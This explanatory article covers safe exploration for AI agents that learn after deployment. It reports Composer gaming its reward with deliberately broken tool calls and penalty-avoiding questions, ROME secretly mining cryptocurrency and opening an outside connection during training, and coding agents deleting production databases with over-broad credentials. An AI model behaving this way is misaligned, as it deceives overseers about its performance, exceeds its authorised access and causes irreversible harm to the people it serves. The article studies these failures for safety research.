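# Keeping AI agents safe while they learn in deployment

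## Trial and error when some mistakes are permanent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. It acts, observes the result and receives a numerical score. Most of this learning happens in simulators and laboratories, where a bad move wastes a few seconds of computing. An agent that keeps learning after its release tries out actions on real files, machines and people, and some of its mistakes are permanent. Research on how such an agent can improve without doing lasting harm is called safe exploration. It is part of the wider field of safe reinforcement learning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines as learning to maximize expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints, during learning, deployment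 or both.

Most early examples of this problem involved helicopters, rovers and robot arms, but it also arises when a language model operates a company's software.

### The office agent

Suppose a company has an agent tidy its files and databases and learn as it goes. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as which files are in which folders, what the databases contain, and who has access to them. The actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to software, for example to search a folder, rename a file, merge two tables, or delete a database. After each action the agent receives a reward, say a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how quickly staff find what they are looking for. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen, and learning changes that rule.

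The standard mathematical model of such a situation is the Markov decision process. Tuynman and Ortner (2022), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, write it as $M = (S, A, p, r, s_1)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions and $s_1$ the starting state. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives a random reward with mean $r(s,a)$ and leads to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The learner initially knows neither $p$ nor $r$.

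"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything in the past that still matters. This requirement is hard to meet in an office. For example, if last night's backup failed and the agent's description of the state doesn't record it, a recoverable deletion and an unrecoverable one are the same event in the model.

### Regret, and why a learner tries actions that look inferior

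Regret measures how much worse a learner does, while learning, than a chosen reference policy. In the usual version the reference is the best policy open to someone who knew the whole process in advance. If $\rho^*$ is the long-run average reward of that policy and $r_t$ is what the learner earns at step $t$, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$R_T = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t .$$

Exploration means taking an action partly to find out what it does. Suppose the office agent has a method for spotting duplicate files that earns 0.6 points a step, and has never tried a second method that might earn 0.8 or 0.3. If the second method is the better one and the agent never tries it, regret reaches 200 points after 1,000 steps and keeps growing. Trying it for 20 steps loses 6 points if it turns out to be worse. The agent should clearly try it, but only because the worst possible result is 20 mediocre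 steps.

The need to explore never quite goes away. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, considers a learner that is never reset. Any learner that does reasonably well across a class of environments has regret of at least about $K(M)\log T$ after $T$ steps, where $K(M)$ is a constant measuring how hard the environment is to learn. Boone gives an algorithm that attains this minimum. Almost all of the regret comes from exploration. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand steps and a million, but it never stops growing, so unless $K(M)$ is zero, no trial period is long enough to complete the exploration.

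Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that standard ways of exploring also ignore danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action a small fraction of the time. R-max treats any action the agent does not yet know well as if it gave the highest possible reward. An office agent running R-max would therefore rank an untried command that deletes a database table among its most attractive options.

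### Resets and ergodicity

According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work on reinforcement learning typically assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh each episode. Under either assumption mistakes do no lasting harm, which is why learning theory could accept trial and error for so long.

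Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that typical algorithms run through thousands or millions of trials, and that the environment is usually reset to its starting condition every 100 to 1,000 steps. If engineers train an office agent on a copy of the company's files and restore the copy after each trial, deleting a database spoils only the rest of that trial. In the live system, nobody restores everything every few hundred steps. Sharma and colleagues call this the continuing setting, where there is no separate deployment phase and the agent is judged by the reward it collects over its whole lifetime.

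Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured the effect of resets. In one of their simulations, a robot arm learns to push objects around a table, and it can't reach objects that fall off. As the targets moved closer to the table edge, the share of test runs that ended permanently stuck rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for learners without resets. It stayed at zero for learners with resets, which is not very surprising, since an agent that someone keeps putting back cannot stay stuck. More tellingly, when the researchers added a shelf just below the table edge, objects went over the edge as often as before, but no run ended stuck because the arm could still reach them.

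The other assumption is ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a process ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other state by following some suitable policy, or, informally, if any mistake can be forgiven eventually. They complain that authors present this as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A crashed helicopter does not take off again. (The vocabulary is a mess. Boone calls this property "communicating" and keeps "ergodic" for the stricter condition that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows.)

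Tuynman and Ortner make the same assumption explicitly and show how it limits the loss from a mistake. They define the diameter $D$ of a process as the largest expected number of steps, over all pairs of states, that the quickest policy needs to get from one to the other. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a mistake loses the agent at most about $D$ points, which it could have earned during the steps it takes to recover. The regret bound they quote for UCRL2, a well-known learning algorithm, grows in proportion to $D$.

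If the office agent deletes the customer database and its only backup, no sequence of tool calls can bring the database back. The diameter $D$ is then infinite, and a bound proportional to $D$ guarantees nothing. If a backup survives and the agent has permission to restore it, the agent can recover everything except what staff entered since the backup ran. If only an administrator can restore it, the restoration works as a reset from outside. Whether a deletion is irreversible, meaning that neither the agent nor its operator can reverse it, therefore depends on the backup as much as on the command.

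Moldovan and Abbeel's solution allows an agent to follow an exploration policy only if it could still return to its home state with probability at least $\delta$ when recalled at a random moment. The agent must also know which return policy to use. In one of their examples, one of two routes certainly leads back, but the agent cannot tell which, so setting out is unsafe. Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, which in practice means intractable for large problems, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check.

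They tested it on a simulated rover that could descend steep slopes on Mars but climb only gentle ones. The ordinary explorer promptly got stuck in a crater. The safe explorer gained more than twice as much information about the terrain at $\delta = 0.98$, and about eleven times as much at $\delta = 0.70$. The comparison makes caution look a little better than it should, because a stuck rover stops learning. An office agent that destroys a company's database can keep learning, while the company bears the loss.

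### Why an average is the wrong measure

A risk of catastrophe that can look tolerable for a single step compounds over many. If the risk is 1% per step, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, which is about 0.37 after 100 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, the agent would need a per-step risk of roughly one in 100,000.

The same logic applies to risks that vary over time. Shaik and Venkataraman write the survival chance as the product of $(1-\varepsilon_t)$ over all steps, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the risk at step $t$. This product shrinks to zero whenever the risk stays above some fixed positive level. Boone's logarithmic bound applies to environments without catastrophes, but its lesson carries over to environments that have them. Exploring less and less often only delays a catastrophe if the learner never stops exploring and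 runs a fixed risk each time.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give an example with rewards. (They use "ergodic" in yet another sense, for a process in which one agent's average over time equals the average over many agents.) A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so a learner that maximizes the average per trip takes the direct route. But a robot that always takes it completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot that takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

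The usual regret objective has the same weakness. It requires average regret per step to approach zero, and Plaut and colleagues observe that a learner can meet this goal while making arbitrarily many, arbitrarily severe mistakes. They propose that the agent instead maximize the product of its payoffs, where each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. By the chain rule of probability, this product equals the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, even if the risks at different steps are not independent. A single step with a payoff near zero therefore brings the whole product near zero, no matter how many safe steps the agent takes.

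### Three sources of harm

Only some of the damage a learning agent does comes from exploration. Suppose the office agent deletes a table of customer records. It may have run an unfamiliar "compact" command to see whether it would free up space. That would be exploration, and the harm would come from the agent not knowing what the command does.

Or the agent may have been quite confident. Months earlier, staff praised it for clearing out old drafts, and it stored a note that old material can be deleted. It then applied the note to the table, which was also old. Here the harm comes from a learned update, a lasting change that experience makes to the agent's weights, memory, tools or instructions. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, lists this as a problem of exploration separate from the danger of trying a catastrophic act. Even an agent that explores safely after deployment may pick up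 harmful behaviour, Barrington argues, because it learns from data over which its makers have less control. *The Memory Trap*, a 2026 paper on how language agents overgeneralize from benign interactions, suggests that the data need not be malicious.

The most mundane possibility is that the agent mistook the live database for the test copy, an error that even an agent that never learns can make. *CASEL* (2026), which deals with tool-using agents of this sort, compares a read-only search with an irreversible transfer when each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The agent can easily repeat the search, but it cannot undo the transfer.

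The distinction matters because the fixes differ. Switching off exploration prevents the experiment with the "compact" command but leaves the bad note in place. Freezing the agent before release prevents both, but it also stops all further improvement, and the agent can still mix up the live and test databases.

### Early answers and what they had in common

Researchers have worried about rare disasters in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s. García and Fernández's survey recounts a 1994 example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of about 311 and a worst case of 44, while another has 310 for both. Heger proposed ranking policies by their worst case. Gaskett tried that approach on a simulated cliff in 2003, and the learner was extremely pessimistic. In 2005 Geibel and Wysotzki instead defined risk as the probability of ending in an "error state". The survey sorts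 the literature into methods that change what the agent maximizes and methods that change how it explores.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems in AI safety. Their example was a cleaning robot that may experiment with mopping strategies but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They judged safe exploration to be arguably the most studied of the five problems. They noted that engineers often rely on hard-coded rules against known dangers, which works as long as the dangers are few and someone can list them in advance.

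An agent needs some prior knowledge to learn safely, because without any it has to visit a damaging state before it can label it as damaging (García and Fernández, 2012, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*). Occasional help may not be enough to make up for missing knowledge. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case a learner that seldom asks for help does arbitrarily badly. García and Fernández's algorithm gets its prior knowledge from a baseline policy that is safe but mediocre, and stores examples of that policy at work. A new situation counts as known if it lies within a set distance of a stored example. In known situations the agent makes small random changes to its actions and looks for improvements. In unknown ones it hands control back to the baseline. García and Fernández tested the algorithm on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering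 and a business simulation.

Almost every later method needs the same three things. One is a safe starting point, which can be a policy or a safe set. A safe set is a collection of states or choices for which the method can show that harm is still avoidable or that a constraint is met. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts with such a set and explores cautiously outward. For the office agent, the safe set might consist of searching, reading and working on copies.

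The agent also needs a way to infer whether actions it has not tried are safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover could measure a slope from a distance before driving down it, and García and Fernández rely on similarity to past cases. Similarity is less reliable in an office, where two commands that differ by one word can do very different things.

Finally, the agent needs a fallback action for when it or its overseer rejects the action it was about to take. Leaving a file where it is and asking a person is often enough. But stopping can sometimes cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave the records split between two systems, with neither usable.

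## How language model agents learn after release

The office agent's note that it may delete old material is about the simplest kind of learned update, a line of text that the agent writes down and reads again later. Language models also adapt within a conversation, but that adaptation disappears when the conversation ends. An agent built on a language model can store lasting changes in four places: the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), a memory of saved notes, a collection of tools, and the standing instructions that the agent reads before every task.

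| Channel | What it stores | When it takes effect | Who can inspect it | Whether other copies share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | New values for some or all of the weights | When the developer loads the new weights, hours to months later | The developer can test the new version but cannot read what it has learned | Every copy that runs the new version |
| Memories and notes | Text: facts, plans, records of past cases | The next time the agent loads the memory, often at its next step | Anyone with access to the files | Only copies that read the same memory |
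| Tools the agent writes | Programs and saved procedures | The next time an agent calls the tool | Anyone with access who can follow the code | Copies that use the same tool collection |
| Revised instructions | Text that comes before every task | Usually the next session | Whoever manages the agent's settings | Every copy with the same settings |

Coding agents already have the last three. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent framework called iFlow CLI. Its agent keeps a to-do file across sessions and can rewrite it. The framework also stores memory at three levels, for one user, one project or everyone, and loads the relevant memories before each step. A mistaken note can therefore affect the next action, and the level at which it is stored determines how many other agents it misleads. Users can also package multi-step procedures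 for reuse, add tools and rewrite the instructions. A change that people make by hand counts as the agent's learning only if the agent's experience prompted it.

Text is easy to read, but its effects can be hard to foresee, as with the note about old material. The effects of a saved tool can be hard to foresee too. Suppose the office agent writes a script that archives duplicate files, and the script works well in the folder where the agent tried it. A second copy of the agent may then run the script in a different folder without rereading the code or knowing what the first copy assumed. Notes and tools can also weaken the safe habits that a developer trained into the model, which is one reason to test updates before they take effect.

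### Cursor's Tab model

Weight updates are the hardest to inspect and usually reach the most copies. Most developers release new weights every few months, but Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does so several times a day. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the model learns from those key presses.

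They use a policy gradient method. The model behaves partly at random, the training system scores each action, and training then makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

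$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's length, among other things.

The method needs data from the same version of the model that is being trained. After each update, the existing data come from an older version, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data. When the post came out, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

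The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and almost all of the improvement came from making fewer suggestions that users ignored.

Tab is close to ideal for learning by trial and error with real users. Its more than 400 million requests a day provide plenty of data, and a rejected suggestion changes nothing in the user's files.

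### Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so its mistakes can do more damage. In March 2026 Cursor described how it had extended live training to this agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor did this because a simulation can imitate a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer. Training on real use removes the need to imitate either. Each training cycle has five steps.

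1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. One cycle takes in billions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write.
2. Cursor's software turns these responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes.
3. The training system works out how to change all of the model's weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
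4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything they measure.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and begins again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, speed matters because it means the data comes from a model close to the one being trained. The signal is still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of interactions to make progress.

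The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the test suites, CursorBench, as a collection of tasks from the company's own engineers, with a median of 181 changed lines of code per task. The suite measures whether the code works, how good it is, and how efficiently and helpfully the agent behaves. These are sensible measures for a coding company, but an agent could do well on all of them and still very occasionally delete something important.

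Cursor measured the effect of live training with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. With the new version, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The improvements are modest, but they may accumulate for a company that releases several versions a day. None of the three measures would reveal rare damage, because if Composer wiped a customer's database, the test would count it only as a single dissatisfied message.

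Live training also taught Composer two ways of gaming its reward. The first was to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor's system originally threw out any example containing an invalid tool call, so these examples could never count against the model.

For example, suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores -1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, while a broken call gets no score. Training makes genuine attempts less likely but does not penalize broken calls, so the share of broken calls rises. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

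The second behaviour was harder to recognize as a fault, because careful agents often should ask before making a risky edit. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead. The reward never penalized asking too many questions. Composer was therefore learning to ask questions to avoid penalties, and these looked much like sensible questions. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

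Jackson and Trapani's team argue that live training makes this kind of cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheating model scores higher, whereas real users complain, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. The argument is reasonable for faults that users notice quickly, and Jackson and colleagues say that feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit. But if an agent breaks a backup that nobody needs until spring, the model may have been rewarded and gone through hundreds of new versions by then.

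### Learning from situations that happen once

Before any live use, Composer's ordinary training runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares the results. A live request happens only once, for one user, with that user's files as they are at the time.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", presents a research system for training an agent while it is in use. Two processes run side by side. In one, the agent handles each situation once, a program scores the result, and the system saves the whole exchange in a buffer. In the other, once the buffer holds enough exchanges, the system draws a random batch and uses it to update an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the original model. It then loads the adapter into the running agent.

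Because data is scarce, the system uses each exchange for several updates. Older exchanges come from earlier versions of the agent, so the system corrects for this by comparing how likely the old and new versions are to give the same response. It also limits how much a badly outdated exchange can change the weights. With one of the training algorithms, keeping exchanges in use for longer improved performance up to 25 updates, but beyond that training became unstable and collapsed.

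The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small language model that had to follow several complicated rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. Without learning, the defender resisted 27.2% of the time. The defender then worked through 100 situations in five groups of 20, and after each group the researchers tested it on groups it had not yet seen. With the best training algorithm, it resisted in 61.2% of these tests. A defender that kept past examples in its prompt resisted in only 28.3%. The trained defender also forgot less of what it had learned earlier.

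An agent can learn a lot from situations it meets only once, at least when an automatic check can score them. Fallah and colleagues' experiment reproduced the scarcity of data in live use but not the danger, because a failed conversation harmed nobody. Their published algorithm also does not test updates before the agent uses them, so the agent immediately acts on what it has learned.

### The ROME incident

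Developers do most of their riskier training in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. *Let It Flow* describes an agent called ROME that was trained this way, using reinforcement learning on tasks that involved writing and running code. During training, ROME used some of its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to a computer outside the sandbox. Neither action was requested or needed for any of the tasks.

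A firewall first flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. The training curves had not revealed a problem. The team suspected a configuration error or a break-in, but the alerts recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern. The researchers then compared the alert times with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

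*Let It Flow* describes this behaviour as a side effect of optimizing an agent that can use tools. That may be right, but the paper doesn't establish how the behaviour arose. It doesn't report how many episodes there were or compare the agent with the model before reinforcement learning. The rewards may have encouraged the behaviour, or the agent may have found it by chance while trying things out.

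ROME was still in training, so this is not a case of learning after release. It is relevant because developers do most exploration during training to keep it away from the real world. The team's software could reset a sandbox after an episode, but that could not undo network traffic already sent or recover the cost of the computing time. The team responded by writing training examples in which the agent avoids such behaviour, including irreversible operations that nobody has explicitly authorized. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the agent.

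### What a single wrong tool call can cost

Released agents have done more conventional damage. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was running in Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. Rental companies temporarily lost access to bookings and customer records.

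Railway, which hosted the database, published its own report, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to the report, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access key on the user's computer. The key gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task required. The agent used it to send one deletion request, which Railway's system carried out immediately. Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.

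The backups also seemed to be gone. Neither the agent nor PocketOS could recover the data, so for them the deletion was irreversible. But Railway restored the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

When asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had decided on its own to delete the database to "fix" a mismatch in login details, and that it should have asked first. This confession, which the press emphasized, is weak evidence because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action regardless of what led to it. The record of the deletion request is more useful.

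*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes the other well-documented case, from February, when Grigorev was moving a website with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases and lists the existing ones in a "state file". The file was on an old laptop, so Terraform had no record of what existed and began to build everything again.

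Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. He then copied over an archive from the old laptop. The agent unpacked it, replaced the current state file with the old one, and ran Terraform's command to destroy everything listed in the state file. That file now listed the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' work. The command also deleted the backups Grigorev could see. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy he could not see and restored it after 24 hours, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

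The destroy command would have been a reasonable way to clean up duplicates, but a file that had changed a little earlier made it disastrous. The office agent's missing backup record was a similar problem. Claude had also advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He blames himself and now runs such commands by hand.

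Neither account shows that the agent was learning at the time, or mentions new weights, a saved note or a revised instruction as a cause. An agent that never changes could have made the same mistakes. Cursor was involved in the PocketOS case, but its live training applies to its own model, Composer, and the agent in that case ran on a model from Anthropic. The cases do show how much damage one wrong tool call can do.

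News reports are weak evidence of how often this happens, partly because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong. They can also be mistaken. In October 2026 a story spread that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality series, although Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) noted that AI's role was disputed. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved.

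Responsibility is harder to settle when people and agents work on the same system. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) recounts a dispute over outages at Amazon. An internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and someone later removed the reference. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

### How much live agents explore

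Most deliberate exploration happens in training, but live attempts still involve some chance. A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different commands on different days. Cursor's live training learns from these differences. Cursor says that random variation is part of its method for Tab, but it has not said how much variation it allows for Composer, or whether it ever increases it to collect more informative data. Each release is also an experiment, because nobody knows exactly how a new version will behave until people use it.

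Coding agents also explore in a more ordinary sense. They search folders, read files and run tests to learn about their environment before they change anything. This is usually harmless. Exploration is worrying when an agent can't predict the result of a command that can change something, but runs it anyway, as the office agent did with "compact".

It is not known how often released agents do that. Cursor's posts give no figure, and the rate can't be calculated from the incident reports. Even a very low rate could matter at the scale of these products. If an agent service made ten million tool calls a day, and one in a million was an unpredictable command that destroyed something, it would cause about ten such losses a day. A test suite of a thousand tasks, with a hundred tool calls in each, would have about a 90% chance of turning up no such commands.

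## Asking for help instead of trying

An agent that can't predict what a command will do can ask someone instead of running it to find out. The office agent could have asked an administrator what "compact" does. But each question takes up someone's time, so a useful agent has to ask less as it learns more. Whether it can do that safely is partly a mathematical question, and some of the answers are discouraging.

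### An agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that meet a standard called strong asymptotic optimality. The standard requires that, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, since no policy could do better from inside the trap.

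Cohen and colleagues prove that even this forgiving standard is dangerous. For an agent that meets it, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognizable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", because a once-capable agent that could not destroy itself even if it tried must have lost much of its ability to act.

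The proof relies on requiring the agent to succeed in every environment. Suppose an agent has run a command 50 times with poor results. In some possible environment consistent with everything it has seen, the 51st run brings perfect reward forever. To eventually do well in that environment too, the agent must run the command again, and the same reasoning applies after every further poor result, so it can never stop for good. If each run carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving them all is zero.

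The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-perfect reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. That assumption seems safe for an office. But the theorem gives no timescale, and it can be good for something to become "inaccessible". If an administrator permanently removes the office agent's permission to delete databases, deletion becomes inaccessible without making anyone worse off.

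The theorem also doesn't apply to a learner that gives up on meeting the standard. An agent that weighs the risks by its own beliefs may eventually decide that further exploration isn't worth it, and Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, a person or system that can choose the next action on its behalf. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by doing so. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, this probability falls to zero. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The researchers tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where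 the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and outscored both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents.

However, Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it follows its own plan, it can still enter a trap if it has generalized badly from what it has seen. The office agent's note about deleting old material would cause this kind of failure.

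### The mentor model

Mentee is an idealized agent that reasons about every computable environment, which no real computer could do. Plaut and colleagues set up a problem with more modest requirements. Each of $T$ steps goes as follows.

1. The agent sees an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers that describes its situation.
2. It either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows it the action $\pi^m(x_t)$, where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and that action takes effect.
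3. The step has a payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ between 0 and 1, the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet.

The agent never sees the payoffs. This is realistic, because someone who runs a risky command without causing harm still doesn't know whether the risk was zero or one in a hundred.

As before, the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all $T$ steps. Regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

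$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

As the horizon $T$ grows, a good algorithm's total expected regret must go to zero, and so must the share of steps on which it asks for help. The regret requirement is much stricter than the usual one, which is only that the average regret per step goes to zero.

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. For any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

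$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The left side compares the safety, in situation $x$, of the mentor's action for $x$ and the mentor's action for $x'$. The two can differ by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the situations. If $L$ is 0.1 and the situations are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's action for $x'$ in $x$ adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

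### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than $T$. This means that in some problems the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. The result holds even if the agent knows $L$ and every future situation in advance.

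To see why, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, with the highest risk in the middle of the section. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an agent that gets an answer about one section learns nothing about the others.

If the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. The agent can only guess in those sections, so it picks the risky action about 450,000 times. With $L = 1$, each risky action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent's chance of surviving all 450,000 is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

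The construction works whenever there are far more sections than questions and far more steps than sections. It is a worst case because it treats an administrator's policy as 10,000 unrelated decisions, whereas decisions in a real office follow patterns.

### An algorithm that asks less and less

Plaut and colleagues' positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that isn't too flexible. Learning theorists measure flexibility in two ways. One is the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. For example, the class of rules "archive every file older than some cut-off age" has a VC dimension of 1. For one file, some cut-offs archive it and others keep it, but for two files of different ages, no cut-off archives the newer one and keeps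 the older.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on even the best learner by choosing each new situation based on what came before. For the cut-off rules it is infinite if ages can take any value, because the opponent can always pick an age between those of the oldest file the learner knows to keep and the newest it knows to archive. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works against any sequence of situations if the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are somewhat random, so that they can't all fall in a tiny range chosen to cause trouble.

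The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and it gives each policy the same weight. It then does the following at every step.

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. It picks a policy from the list, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and looks at the action that this policy recommends.
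3. It searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even the most similar one is too far away, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one is. If situations are one-dimensional and we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent that takes a million steps makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of about 1 in 10,000, for a total added risk of about 1%. Over a billion steps it makes about 1,000 mistakes, but it also sets a stricter similarity threshold, so each adds only about 1 in a million and the total falls to 0.1%. The agent also asks for help less often, on about 3% of steps instead of about 10%.

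The algorithm doesn't need to know $L$, but it does need some assumption like local generalization. Without one, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove this is impossible even for some classes with a finite VC dimension.

### When actions change what comes next

This model leaves out two things that matter in an office. It doesn't reward useful work, because the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. It also doesn't penalize the agent for getting itself into a terrible position, because the regret formula compares the agent with a mentor facing the same sequence of situations.

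*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes both limitations. The agent and the mentor start from the same state in a Markov decision process where some moves are permanent, and each then follows its own path. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor's first action leads to a state that gives 1 point per step forever, and the agent's leads to one that gives nothing, the agent's regret after $T$ steps is $T-1$.

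The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The starting point is a learner that sees the right answer after every step. Suppose it makes at most 5 mistakes. In the first reduction, the learner sees the answer only after some steps, which are chosen at random. If it sees one answer in ten, it makes at most 50 mistakes on average.

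The second reduction adds the similarity check. If $L$ is 1 and the agent asks for help whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.0001 away, each of the 50 mistakes adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most 0.005.

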